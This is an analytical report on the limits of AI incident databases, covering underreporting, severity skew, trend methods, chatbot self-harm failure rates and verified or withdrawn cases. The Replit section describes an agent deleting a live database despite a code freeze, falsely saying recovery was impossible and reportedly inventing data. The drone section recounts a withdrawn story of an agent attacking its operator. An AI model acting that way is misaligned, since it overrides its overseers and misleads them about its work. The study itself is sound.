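These accounts concern online abuse in general, but a report by two Indian organisations, the Rati Foundation and Tattle, covers AI-manipulated images. It found that they were involved in about 10% of cases at a nationwide abuse helpline, often for blackmail or public shaming, according to a summary in StopVAW's *India* (2025). The figure covers only people who contacted the helpline, and there is no reliable total for abuse overall to apply it to. Estimates of the prevalence of technology-facilitated violence against women range from 16% to 58%, according to UN Women's *How AI is exacerbating technology-facilitated violence against women and girls* (2026).

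Sexual deepfakes are therefore probably both overrepresented and underreported. They make up a large share of the recorded harms to children, for example, but may still be recorded in only a small fraction of cases. Hundreds of entries do not mean that the databases cover this harm well.

At work, people may stay silent to protect their jobs. Li and colleagues suggest that employees and students deliberately hide unauthorised use of generative AI, so the record contains few such cases even if they are common. An employee who says that a chatbot caused an error may be admitting to breaking company rules, and one who blames the employer's own software risks a conflict with the employer.

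Settlements can also end a public account early, as in Megan Garcia's case against Character Technologies, where the parties did not disclose the terms. No figures seem to exist for how many AI harms stay out of the record because of settlement terms or fear of dismissal.

### Countries, languages and companies

The United States, Britain and China accounted for about 60% of the 905 incidents AIAAIC listed in May 2024, according to Agarwal and Nene. The United States alone had 424. India had 21 and Canada 18, although India has about 35 times as many people. No African or Latin American country had more than 18 entries of its own. People in some countries use AI much more than in others, but a difference this large probably reflects reporting as well as use.

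African incidents made up an average of about 1.3% of AIM's total and 4.2% of the AIID's between February 2020 and July 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*. Almost a fifth of the world's people live in Africa. Most of the recorded incidents involve deepfakes, scams, fraud and similar harms, which people can often recognise without access to the underlying system. The article attributes the gap to harms that never become public, not to the databases.

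But the collection method seems to matter too. The AIID's African share is about three times AIM's, even though AIM's software scans far more articles. The AIID's editors deliberately search African news sites and fact-checking services. This gap suggests that AIM is missing some African harms that are already public, although the databases' different definitions could also contribute to it.

A single AIM record can also cover harms across a whole continent. OECD's *AI Drives 55% of Cybercrime Across Africa* (2026) summarizes an Interpol report that linked AI to 55% of reported cybercrime on the continent and put losses at $484 million. The word "Drives" in the title overstates the finding. AIM's summary says that AI is "linked to" these crimes, and it may have played only a small part in some of them.

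Richards and colleagues write that the AIID's media reports are almost exclusively in English. Jiao and colleagues also used mainly English sources, and they did not record where each incident happened, so they cannot say which countries' children are missing from their data. Language models have made translation easy, so it is now harder to know which local outlets exist and which to trust than to translate their reports. One editor's search produced the cluster of Kosovo entries, which shows how much a deliberate effort can add.

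*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, finds that large companies from English-speaking countries are also overrepresented. In its data, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission except Alphabet, Google's parent. Incident counts depend partly on the size of a company's user base and partly on contributors' interests. Richards and colleagues found seven AIID incidents about police use of ShotSpotter, which locates gunfire from sound recordings, and suspect this focus partly reflects what a small team of editors chose to submit.

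### What other sources can add

Informal sources fill some of these gaps, but each leaves out people of its own:

| Harm that databases tend to miss | Where it does appear | Who is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable pay and automated penalties for gig workers | Reddit posts | Workers who do not use Reddit or fear that their employer will identify them |
| Sexual deepfakes of private individuals | Abuse helplines | Victims who tell nobody |
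| Gradual isolation of heavy chatbot users | Relatives' accounts | People who live alone and do not see a problem |
| Biased credit or benefit decisions | Audits, ombudsmen's reports and academic studies | Groups that nobody has compared |
| Dependence in young children | Parents' complaints | Children whose parents notice nothing |

Gig workers benefit most clearly from an informal source. Someone who depends on an app for income can complain on Reddit under an invented name, without needing a journalist or a lawyer. Such complaints are common in the Reddit study, whereas Ledford had to search the AIID for labour incidents one keyword at a time.

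Informal sources help much less when nobody knows that an AI system was involved. A rejected applicant who doesn't suspect this will not post about it, sue or call a helpline, and a reporter will not write about the case. Language is another gap that informal sources share with incident databases. The Reddit study may have misread posts in languages other than English, and most of the lawsuits and support groups that the press covers are in North America.

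Some of the best evidence on missing harms is also aggregate, which databases handle badly. Helplines publish percentages because details of individual cases could expose their callers, and a comparison of loan refusals shows a difference between groups without identifying who was wrongly refused. Because of the AIID's rules on aggregate claims, an analyst who searches only its incidents will miss much of this evidence even after it is published.

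## What incident counts show about severity and trends

An incident database covers only the harms that reach it, which limits what its entries can show about severity and trends. A study of a lender's records, by contrast, can report a refusal rate because it covers everyone who applied.

### How a few severe harms can dominate a record

In an invented example, AI causes 10,000 minor harms and 100 severe ones in a year. News stories cover 0.1% of the minor harms and 20% of the severe ones. Forum posts describe 2% of the minor harms but only 1% of the severe ones, because some victims of severe harm are dead or too ill to write.

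| | Minor | Severe | Severe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harms | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |
| News-based database | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| Forum | 200 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Database and forum combined | 210 | 21 | 9% |

Every entry in the news-based database could be accurate, and a reader would still conclude that most AI harm is severe. This is severity skew. It depends only on how much likelier a severe harm is to enter the record:

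recorded odds = true odds × (p for severe harms / p for minor harms)

Here "odds" means the number of severe harms for each minor one, and p is the probability that a harm is included in the database. The true odds are 0.01, but news coverage makes severe harms 200 times as likely as minor ones to be included, so the database holds two severe harms for each minor one.

Combining the two sources does not give the true share of 1%. The 9% in the last row depends on how many forum posts the analyst happened to collect. With twice as many posts, it would be about 5%.

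Severity skew can also produce a false trend. If the share of minor harms that newspapers cover falls to 0.05% the next year, the database will have 5 minor entries and 20 severe ones. The severe share of entries will rise from 67% to 80% even though the harms themselves have not changed.

Sources differ in the severity of the harms they record. Deaths are prominent in the lawsuits, while everyday frustration is the largest category on Reddit. Hoffmann (2025) warns in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* that the AI Incident Database (AIID) overrepresents events that grab attention or fit a current debate. Even severe harms get little news coverage. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* reviewed news coverage since November 2022 and found 71 articles about psychiatric crises linked to chatbots, covering only 36 separate cases. By comparison, the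 Human Line Project collected 185 usable accounts through its form in six months.

### How databases grade severity

Measuring severity skew requires a consistent way of grading harm. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, designed a taxonomy for the AIID that separates tangible from intangible harm, and harm that has happened from harm that may yet happen. Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that 214 incidents, less than a third of the database, had these labels. Hoffmann adds that CSET had not chosen its original sample at random, so the labelled incidents did not represent the rest.

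The MIT AI Incident Tracker covers far more of the database because it uses a language model to grade incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it has classified 1,600 AIID incidents. The current scale, described in the Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, has 13 types of harm, including physical, financial and psychological harm. The model grades each incident for each type, from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic". "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the scale does not distinguish a trivial harm from one the reporter never asked about. The scale also leaves out diffuse harms, such as job losses, that build up over many events.

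The initiative tested an earlier version with ten types of harm in a small pilot, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently graded ten incidents, which gave 100 pairs of severity grades. The researchers measured agreement with a quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed squared differences / squared differences expected by chance)

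The agreement score squares the differences between ratings, so a difference of three levels counts nine times as much as a difference of one. The two reviewers scored 0.31, conventionally labelled "fair", which means their squared differences were still 69% of what chance would produce. They agreed more, at 0.56, when they assigned each incident to a risk level under the EU AI Act.

Several language models beat 0.31 on severity, but the comparison favors them. The 0.31 measures agreement between the two reviewers, while the models' scores measure agreement with the grades the reviewers settled on after discussion. An agreed grade is usually closer to both reviewers' original grades than those were to each other, so it is easier to match. Haiku 4.5, one of the models that most clearly beat the human score, was also the least consistent. Across three runs on the same incident, it repeated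 its answers 69% of the time on average over all five classification tasks, compared with 94% for Opus 4.6.

The pilot's ten types of harm did not include psychological harm, which the initiative added later. According to the tracker's site, its model now agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and an article on this is forthcoming. Until it appears, there is no published test of how well the tracker grades psychological harm, the kind at issue in most chatbot cases.

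### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The AIID's yearly total grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to TIME. Incidents with moderate or high severity in several categories almost doubled between 2023 and 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*. If both figures are right, their share of the yearly total rose by up to a third in one year.

AI may have become more dangerous, but the same figures could arise if contributors submitted fewer trivial cases, or if reporters wrote longer stories, which would give a language model more types of harm to find in each. Atherton told TIME that greater media scrutiny explains part of the overall growth. Growth was also uneven. Reports of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, while those involving malicious users had risen eightfold since 2022.

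An analyst comparing two years can divide one year's count by the other's. Using the relation N ≈ E × h × p × d from earlier sections:

N₂/N₁ ≈ (E₂/E₁) × (h₂/h₁) × (p₂/p₁) × (d₂/d₁)

A trend can be easier to estimate than a total, but only if reporting (p) and duplication (d) stay the same. They then cancel out, even if nobody knows their values, and the change in harm per use (h) is the change in the count divided by the change in exposure (E).

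Automated vehicles come closest to meeting that condition, because US law requires companies to report certain crashes. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 qualifying crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, a 1.9-fold rise. But they estimated that the vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to about 5.4.

The 2025 mileage is the weakest figure here. The researchers estimated it by scaling up Waymo's own mileage to the whole industry. To estimate Waymo's share, they averaged its 49% share of miles and its 68% share of crash reports, although a share of crash reports does not measure mileage. With 68% alone, the industry would have driven about 137 million miles in 2025 and the crash rate would be 7.5. With 49%, the rate would be 4.4. The rate falls in both cases, but by anywhere from a fifth to more than half.

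### A format for questions about trends

Mengesha and colleagues worked through the vehicle example to demonstrate a method they call SORT. An analyst specifies a subject, an opportunity for harm, a risk event to count and a timeframe. Their main example concerns chatbots and self-harm:

- **Subject:** conversations between US users and chatbots
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm
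- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them
- **Timeframe:** a calendar year, here 2024 compared with 2025

The risk event is a bad response, whether or not it leads to injury or death. A conversation in which a chatbot fails to discourage self-harm counts the same whether the user later feels better or dies that night. Counting these events can therefore show whether bad responses became more common, but not whether their consequences became more severe.

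The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately, using the best available kind of evidence:

| Tier | Method | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement | An authoritative source has the number, as with crash filings |
| 2 | Combining partial sources | No single source is complete |
| 3 | Experts' estimates | Public figures do not support even a rough calculation |
| 4 | No estimate | The experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

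The result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates. When exposure rises, the trend is "escalating" if harm per exposure also rises, and "mitigating" if harm per exposure falls, even if total harm is growing. When exposure falls, the trend is "concentrating" if harm per exposure rises and "receding" if it falls. A question that the evidence cannot settle is "unclassifiable".

### What the databases contributed

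Before estimating the true number of bad responses, Mengesha and colleagues searched the databases for a lower bound. That search, described earlier, found many composite narratives but few individual cases. The counts are too small to show a trend even under the researchers' own rules. Their software is supposed to abstain if either period has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two in the AIID and one in the cleaned AIM data. They still describe the database figures as "directionally consistent" with their main estimate.

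The method treats database figures as a "hard lower bound", but the software's estimate of 10,014 to 110,025 harms in the AIID for 2025 is not one. Nearly all of that estimate comes from two composite narratives, and neither provides a count of bad responses to people seeking support. One is about users who show signs of suicidal thoughts, who can still get good answers. The other is about harmful chatbot personas, which can exist without any vulnerable person having used them.

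Other questions in the study had the same problem. Twenty-one entries on deepfake investment scams in 2025 yielded victim counts from 23 to 970,166. Six entries from 2024 on wrongful arrests after a facial recognition error yielded counts from 15 to 71. The American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group that compiles such cases, had documented two for that year and ten in total.

The software seems better at finding relevant entries than at estimating how many people each one covers, which is where the wide ranges come from. On the chatbot question, its agreement with human raters about which entries matched averaged 0.81, compared with 0.68 among the raters themselves. That average includes one perfect match, which the researchers suspect happened because a rater had seen the software's answers.

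### From 0.15% of users to 4 million conversations

The main estimate starts with the figure in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.15% of active users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The estimate does not depend on incident reports.

To estimate weekly US users of all chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues multiplied ChatGPT's weekly users by 18%, the share in the United States, and divided by ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic. The result was about 34 million in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They then applied the 0.15% rate to each week's users and added up the results, getting about 4 million at-risk conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

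They then used OpenAI's published test results to estimate the share of these conversations in which the chatbot responded badly: 60% up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, after GPT-5 launched, and 8% from October, after an update to GPT-5. That gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| At-risk conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
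| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Harm per exposure fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level (1.7/3). The paper misprints the fraction as 3/1.7 but gives nearly the right answer. The classification is "mitigating" because chatbots became safer per at-risk conversation, even though the total number of harmful conversations grew.

If the estimates are roughly right, the databases recorded almost none of the harmful conversations. The six individual cases in the AIID for 2025 would amount to about one for every 700,000 such conversations. The databases must have recorded a far higher fraction of the deaths.

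Yearly totals also hide what happened within 2025. Applying the same assumptions month by month gives approximately:

| Month | At-risk conversations | Harmful share | Harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 220,000 | 60% | 130,000 |
| July 2025 | 1 million | 60% | 630,000 |
| December 2025 | 1.6 million | 8% | 130,000 |

By these figures, harmful conversations peaked in July 2025 and by December had fallen back to their January 2024 level, despite a sevenfold rise in use. Mengesha and colleagues write that "absolute harm is increasing", which is true of the yearly totals but not of the last months of 2025. They acknowledge that their method cannot detect a spike and reversal within a period. Lawsuits against OpenAI multiplied in November 2025, after the harm they concerned had already fallen steeply under these assumptions.

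All of this assumes that OpenAI's figures hold for every company's chatbots, that its test results reflect real conversations, and that the 0.15% never changed.

### If other chatbots differ from ChatGPT

Chatbots differ widely in how they respond to people in distress. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbot configurations on conversations about teenagers' mental health. Without special instructions, failure rates ranged from 14.0% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the researchers added a prompt telling the chatbot to take account of teenage users, every rate fell, but they still ranged from 7.5% to 43.6%.

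*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) gave four chatbots the same opening message from a simulated suicidal teenage girl. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 asked directly about suicidal intent in their first response. Later in its conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro described a wish to escape through suicide as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions. Grok 4.3 listed crisis lines but also validated the suicidal thoughts.

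The chatbots can also fail in opposite ways. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) summarises a 2025 comparison by the research institute RAND, in which Gemini would not even say how many people die by suicide in the United States each year. ChatGPT and Claude answered that kind of question, but also some about how lethal particular methods are. A single failure rate for all chatbots counts overly cautious refusals and dangerous answers together.

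These tests concern particular models at particular times, so they cannot supply the missing figures for 2024 and 2025. But it is possible to calculate how much the assumption matters. Suppose ChatGPT had 75% of at-risk conversations in 2024 and 65% in 2025, and every other chatbot stayed at a 60% failure rate throughout. The overall rate for 2025 would then be

0.65 × 33% + 0.35 × 60% ≈ 43%

There would be about 5.1 million harmful conversations instead of 4 million, and harm per exposure would fall to 0.71 of its earlier level instead of 0.56. The other chatbots could have cancelled out the improvement only if they had been much safer than ChatGPT in 2024 and then become much worse. If OpenAI's figures for its own product are right, this objection therefore probably doesn't change the direction of the trend.

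The objection is more serious for particular groups. Most of the prominent suicide cases involve teenagers, many of whom use character platforms like Character.AI. Chatbots on these platforms tend to agree with the user. Character.AI grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. If Character.AI's responses got worse, the national average would barely move. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers and character platforms separately.

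### If OpenAI's test results do not reflect real conversations

This is the most doubtful of the three assumptions. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". If ChatGPT failed in 6% of ordinary at-risk conversations in 2024 instead of 60%, and later rates were also ten times lower, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000, but the trend would be the same. The figures of 2.4 and 4 million are therefore unreliable estimates of how much harm occurred.

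The trend depends on how much the models improved relative to one another, and OpenAI's own results differ on this. The estimate of a fall from 60% to 8% implies 87% fewer bad responses. But when clinicians compared 630 responses to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm for OpenAI, they found 52% fewer bad responses from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. With the clinicians' figure, harm per exposure in 2025 would be roughly 0.7 to 0.8 times its 2024 level, depending on how good the first version of GPT-5 was. The clinicians also disagreed with one another about roughly a quarter of the responses they rated across several mental health topics.

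The starting point is uncertain too. The 60% for the first months of 2024 is a guess, because OpenAI published no comparable results for the models before GPT-4o, which came out that May.

OpenAI's tests also count any response that does not fully comply with its guidelines as "bad", whereas the risk event in the question is a response that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The broader category presumably includes a sympathetic answer that leaves out a helpline number, even though such an answer may still discourage self-harm. If the updated models mainly learned to add helpline numbers, the measured improvement would overstate the drop in responses that fit the narrower definition.

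We also cannot assume that the 8% rate lasted. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), researchers sent models self-harm requests with the excuse "This is for a presentation". GPT-5 gave harmful responses 13% of the time, GPT-5.1 54% and GPT-5.2 23%. GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, within the period for which Mengesha and colleagues assume 8%. People seeking support do not typically disguise their requests this way, but the results show that newer models are not always safer.

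OpenAI's later figures depend heavily on the choice of test. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published the following May, reported that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by 50%. If this means that the share of safe responses rose by half, the earlier share was at most 67%, since the new one cannot exceed 100%. The May test used scenarios in which the risk emerged gradually, so this lower figure may be consistent with the October estimate.

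Outside testing has produced less favourable results. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts in all, using the same ones before and after OpenAI introduced a mode for teenagers that August. In the new mode, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the testers considered warranted, and some protections had become worse. The institute tested a different version of ChatGPT by different criteria, so its findings do not refute OpenAI's earlier results, but extending the 8% into 2026 would probably be too optimistic. AI companies partly fund the institute, though it reports that they have no say in its findings.

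### If the 0.15% changed

OpenAI published the 0.15% figure once, in October 2025, and warned that it "may change materially" as its methods improved. OpenAI gave no new figure in its May 2026 post. Mengesha and colleagues applied the 0.15% figure to every week of 2024 and 2025.

This assumption has almost no effect on harm per exposure. They calculated harmful conversations as a share of at-risk conversations, so an error in the 2024 number of at-risk conversations would change both numbers by the same factor and cancel out. The fall to 0.56 comes entirely from the failure rates and from how use was spread over the months.

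The totals are much more sensitive to the 2024 share. If the true share was 0.05%, there were 800,000 harmful conversations that year and five times as many in 2025. If it was 0.25%, there were 4 million in both years. If it was above 0.45%, even the number of at-risk conversations would have fallen, and the classification would change from "mitigating" to "receding".

The share may have been lower in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues cite a survey by the investment firm Rock Health in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information by December 2025, twice as many as a year earlier. If people also became more willing to discuss suicidal thoughts with a chatbot, the harm grew faster than the study estimates.

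The 0.15% may also be inaccurate for October 2025 itself. OpenAI explains that to find most of the relevant conversations, its detection system has to tolerate false alarms. Because the conversations are so rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate matters. Suppose the true share was 0.10% and the system caught 90% of those users, but also flagged 0.06% of everyone else. It would report

0.09% + 0.06% = 0.15%

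and two-fifths of the people it counted would have been flagged by mistake. On the other hand, the figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, whereas the question includes anyone who seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It also counts users, so someone who has five such conversations in a week counts once. These two features make the estimate of at-risk conversations too low, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they outweigh the false alarms.

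### How much confidence the classification deserves

To express the uncertainty in their estimates, Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the harm figures could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction and the exposure figures by a factor of 1.5, then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges. Of the results, 58.6% were "mitigating", 31.6% "unclassifiable" and 9.8% "escalating".

The 58.6% is not the probability that chatbots became safer. With these inputs, harm per exposure falls in about 82% of the random draws and rises in about 14%. The researchers subtract the 14% from the 82% and treat only the difference, about 68%, as classifiable. The rule is deliberately cautious, but the factors of two and 1.5 are rough guesses. If ordinary conversations go wrong a tenth as often as OpenAI's test conversations, a factor of two is too small for the harm totals.

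Only two of the study's five questions, those about vehicles and self-harm, were classified. The other three concern wrongful arrests, deepfake investment scams and AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms. For the scams, the best available source is the FBI's register of internet crime complaints. Complaints about investment fraud rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. But 2025 was the first year the FBI's annual report had a section on AI, so the AI count can't be compared with an earlier figure.

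For cyberattacks, the telecommunications company Verizon publishes breach figures from its own investigators and outside contributors. Breaches at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50 between the two periods, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall probably reflects a change in who contributed data. In both cases, exposure is even harder to measure than harm because criminals don't report failed attempts.

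## Informal reports that were later confirmed or refuted

Any count of incidents assumes that the events in it happened roughly as described. Outsiders can rarely check this, because the evidence is usually in a private chat log or a company's files. In a few well-known cases, though, a regulator, a company or the original witness later confirmed or refuted at least part of the account.

### Apple Card and the 400,000 applicants

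On 7 November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson began tweeting about Apple Card, a credit card that Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs had launched that August. His credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and, by his account, she had the better credit score. He blamed an algorithm that he said discriminated against women. He also complained, in tweets quoted by an article in the AI Incident Database, that six customer service representatives could not see how the algorithm worked.

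Dozens of people described similar experiences, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, whose credit limit was ten times his wife's, according to a Washington Post article stored in the AI Incident Database. Goldman replied that it assessed people individually and never considered gender. Within two days of the first tweet, New York's financial regulator had opened an investigation.

A reporter for Fortune (2019) asked her husband to apply for the card. He got a limit of $7,500, while hers was $20,000, although their credit scores were almost identical. One couple proves little either way, but her result suggests why dozens of stories like Hansson's were weak evidence. Suppose both spouses applied in 100,000 couples, and 1% ended up with a tenfold gap for reasons unrelated to sex. The wife would have the lower limit in about 500 of those 1,000 couples, and these couples would be much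 more likely to reply to Hansson than the 500 in which the husband had the lower limit.

The regulator could look at everyone. New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes a regression analysis of nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch to the first complaints. In a much simplified form, such an analysis estimates

limit = a + b × (1 if the applicant is a woman, 0 if not) + c × credit score

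where b is the difference between women and men with the same credit score. The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, which corresponds to a b close to zero. It also asked Goldman to explain each decision that someone had complained to the department about, and found no unlawful reason in any of them. Spouses who believed they shared their finances typically had different credit scores. In some couples, only one spouse's name was on the mortgage.

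This is good evidence against the claim that Goldman gave women lower limits than equally creditworthy men. It does not show that women and men received the same limits on average. If women's scores were 20 points lower on average and each point added $50 to the limit, women's average limit would be $1,000 lower even if b were zero. The department warned that credit scores can carry past discrimination into present decisions, although lenders may lawfully use them. According to Banking Dive, Hansson said in 2019 that he was alleging a discriminatory outcome, not discriminatory intent. The department tested for both, but it compared outcomes only among people with similar credit.

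The department published no figures from its regression, so outsiders cannot judge how small a bias it could have detected. The Hanssons were probably not in the data, because they lived in a community property state, where spouses generally own jointly what they acquire during the marriage, and New York is not one. The report does not explain why the couple's limits differed. Within days, Goldman raised the limits of Hansson's and Wozniak's wives to match their husbands', which could mean that it had made a mistake or only that it wanted to end the bad publicity.

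Hansson was right about the poor explanations. The department criticised Goldman's customer service and lack of transparency, including a rule that made customers wait six months before they could appeal a credit limit. Goldman dropped the rule after the tweets. Federal law required lenders to explain a refusal but not a low limit.

In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, ordered Apple and Goldman to pay more than $89 million for mishandling customers' disputes and misleading them about interest-free payment plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Goldman, Apple to Pay $89 Million After CFPB Card Probe* (2024). The CFPB also found that Goldman had misled some customers about how it would apply refunds. None of these findings concerned sex discrimination, which Hansson had alleged in 2019, so an analyst who matched accusations to penalties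 by product name would wrongly record his complaint as confirmed.

### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a military aviation summit in London about a drone that had learned in a simulation to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites. It earned points for each site, but a human operator could call off an attack. Hamilton said the drone therefore killed the operator, and when its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to reach it.

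The summit's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, summarised the talk in a blog post, and excerpts went viral on Twitter, according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). The War Zone, a military news site, published the story while still waiting for the Air Force to reply. The site said it was unclear when the test had taken place or what kind of simulation it was.

The corrections listed at the end of Vice's article show how quickly the story was discredited. On the evening of 1 June, the editors put quotation marks around "killed" to make clear that nobody had died. Shortly before 1 a.m., they updated the story because the Air Force had denied running any such simulation. At 7:30 a.m., they added the society's statement that Hamilton had misspoken and had been describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. An Instagram video posted that same day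 presented the simulation as fact (Tuquero, 2023, *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation in which military drone killed*).

All the coverage of Hamilton's claim went back to one talk he gave, and once he withdrew the claim, no other evidence supported it. He had seemed an ideal witness because he was named, senior and in charge of this kind of testing. According to the society's blog post, he had even said "We trained the system".

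The drone claim is better described as withdrawn than disproved, because nobody independent has checked the Air Force's denial. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked the Air Force about the story and got the same answer as other outlets. It reported in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) that it could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run, and had no details of where the thought experiment came from.

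Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible, and it may be, but a plausible outcome is at most a hazard. The AI Incident Database would normally have excluded the simulation even if it had been real, because Atherton and McGregor leave out failures that stay inside testing.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, posted on social media that an AI agent from the coding platform Replit had deleted his live database. He had put the project under a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything. The deleted data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Technology sites reported the posts, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) presented them as Lemkin's claims.

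Replit's chief executive then apologised, according to the headlines of two of the five articles in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*. The apology is strong evidence that the deletion happened, because Replit ran the platform and had a commercial reason to deny a false accusation. OpenAI's confirmation that its agents had taken over DseWiki is persuasive for the same reason.

The agent had also told Lemkin that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment". That statement adds much less evidence, because the same agent wrongly told him that he could not restore the earlier version of the database. He could not have known which statement to believe without checking the database.

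How much data Lemkin lost is less clear. The AI Incident Database's description says that the agent's false statement delayed the recovery, which implies that he got at least some of the data back, but it also mentions "significant data loss". OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), whose text is AI-generated, calls the loss permanent. It also says that the agent invented data to cover up its error, whereas the AI Incident Database reports the invented data without giving a motive. Two analysts could therefore grade the incident differently for severity and deception, although nobody disputes the deletion.

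### The Dutch childcare benefits families

Lemkin's claim quickly led to press coverage and a company apology. The families in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal waited years for confirmation. The ombudsman criticised the tax authority's treatment of them in 2017, but the finding that its risk scoring was unlawful came almost three years later.

The delay mattered because the accusations cost families money and, according to Paeth and colleagues, led to many children being placed in foster care.

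Hansson had blamed an algorithm from the start, though he could not see how it worked. The Dutch families complained about what officials had done to them, and the software's role emerged later. Their complaints were correct, but in 2017 a database editor looking for AI incidents would have had little reason to include them. It is still unclear how many of the false accusations the model caused. Paeth and colleagues attribute the accusations to the model only "in part".

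### What the first witnesses could observe

| Case | What the witness could observe | What the witness could not observe | Who could inspect the system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Card | Two credit limits, and staff who could not explain them | Whether the bank treated women differently | New York's regulator | Poor explanations confirmed, unlawful bias not found |
| Drone simulation | Nothing, since the Air Force says it ran no such test | The whole event | The Air Force | Withdrawn |
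| Replit | A database that had disappeared | Why the agent deleted it | Replit | Deletion confirmed |
| Dutch benefits | Stopped payments and accusations of fraud | How the model scored applicants | The Data Protection Authority | Unfair treatment confirmed first, unlawful scoring later |

In the Apple Card, Replit and Dutch cases, the witnesses' first-hand observations proved accurate. Checking their conclusions about how a system worked, or how it treated other people, required someone with access to its records.

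Hansson, Hamilton and Lemkin all spoke under their own names, so having a named witness did not separate the true claims from the false ones. The number of people making a claim did not separate them either. Dozens of people supported Hansson, but like him, they could not see the bank's model, so they added more examples of the same limited kind of evidence.

Preserved records helped only if they covered the disputed point. Hansson could show that the two credit limits differed, but not why. A log of an agent's commands can show that the agent deleted a database. The matplotlib case was unusually easy to check because the agent's proposal and blog post were public.

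The best second source can inspect the system and has no stake in the answer. New York's regulator came closest to this. Replit and the Air Force were each reporting on themselves. Replit made an embarrassing admission, which is usually stronger evidence than a self-interested denial like the Air Force's. Such a denial can still be true, as Goldman's largely turned out to be.

### Whether the databases corrected their records

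The regulator published its Apple Card findings in March 2021. The title of *Incident 92* in the AI Incident Database appropriately includes "Allegedly". But the description repeats customers' reports that men got much higher limits than women with "equal credit qualifications" and omits that the regulator tested this and found otherwise. A note on harm, part of a separate classification scheme, states as fact that "There was a gender bias in the rates and credit limits".

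Five of the entry's six reports date from 2019. The sixth, a 2021 TechCrunch article called "How the law got it wrong with Apple Card", criticises the legal standard. The entry's Spanish version, the AI Incident Database's *Incidente 92*, had the same description and number of reports in August 2026, more than five years after the finding.

The editors' rules call for a revision when later reporting undermines a "core premise", and the harm to equally qualified women is the core premise here. But Atherton and McGregor make notes about later reversals optional, and they want editors to clean up old records in planned projects rather than one at a time. Their audit priorities are mostly inconsistent names, duplicates, weak dates and overconfident titles. Such an audit could easily miss an old entry with a cautious title and an outdated description.

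Incident 92 can reasonably stay in a collection of allegations, but it becomes a problem when researchers use it as an example of harm. A language model classified it as unfair discrimination, so anyone who counts the incidents in that category will include it unless they read further.

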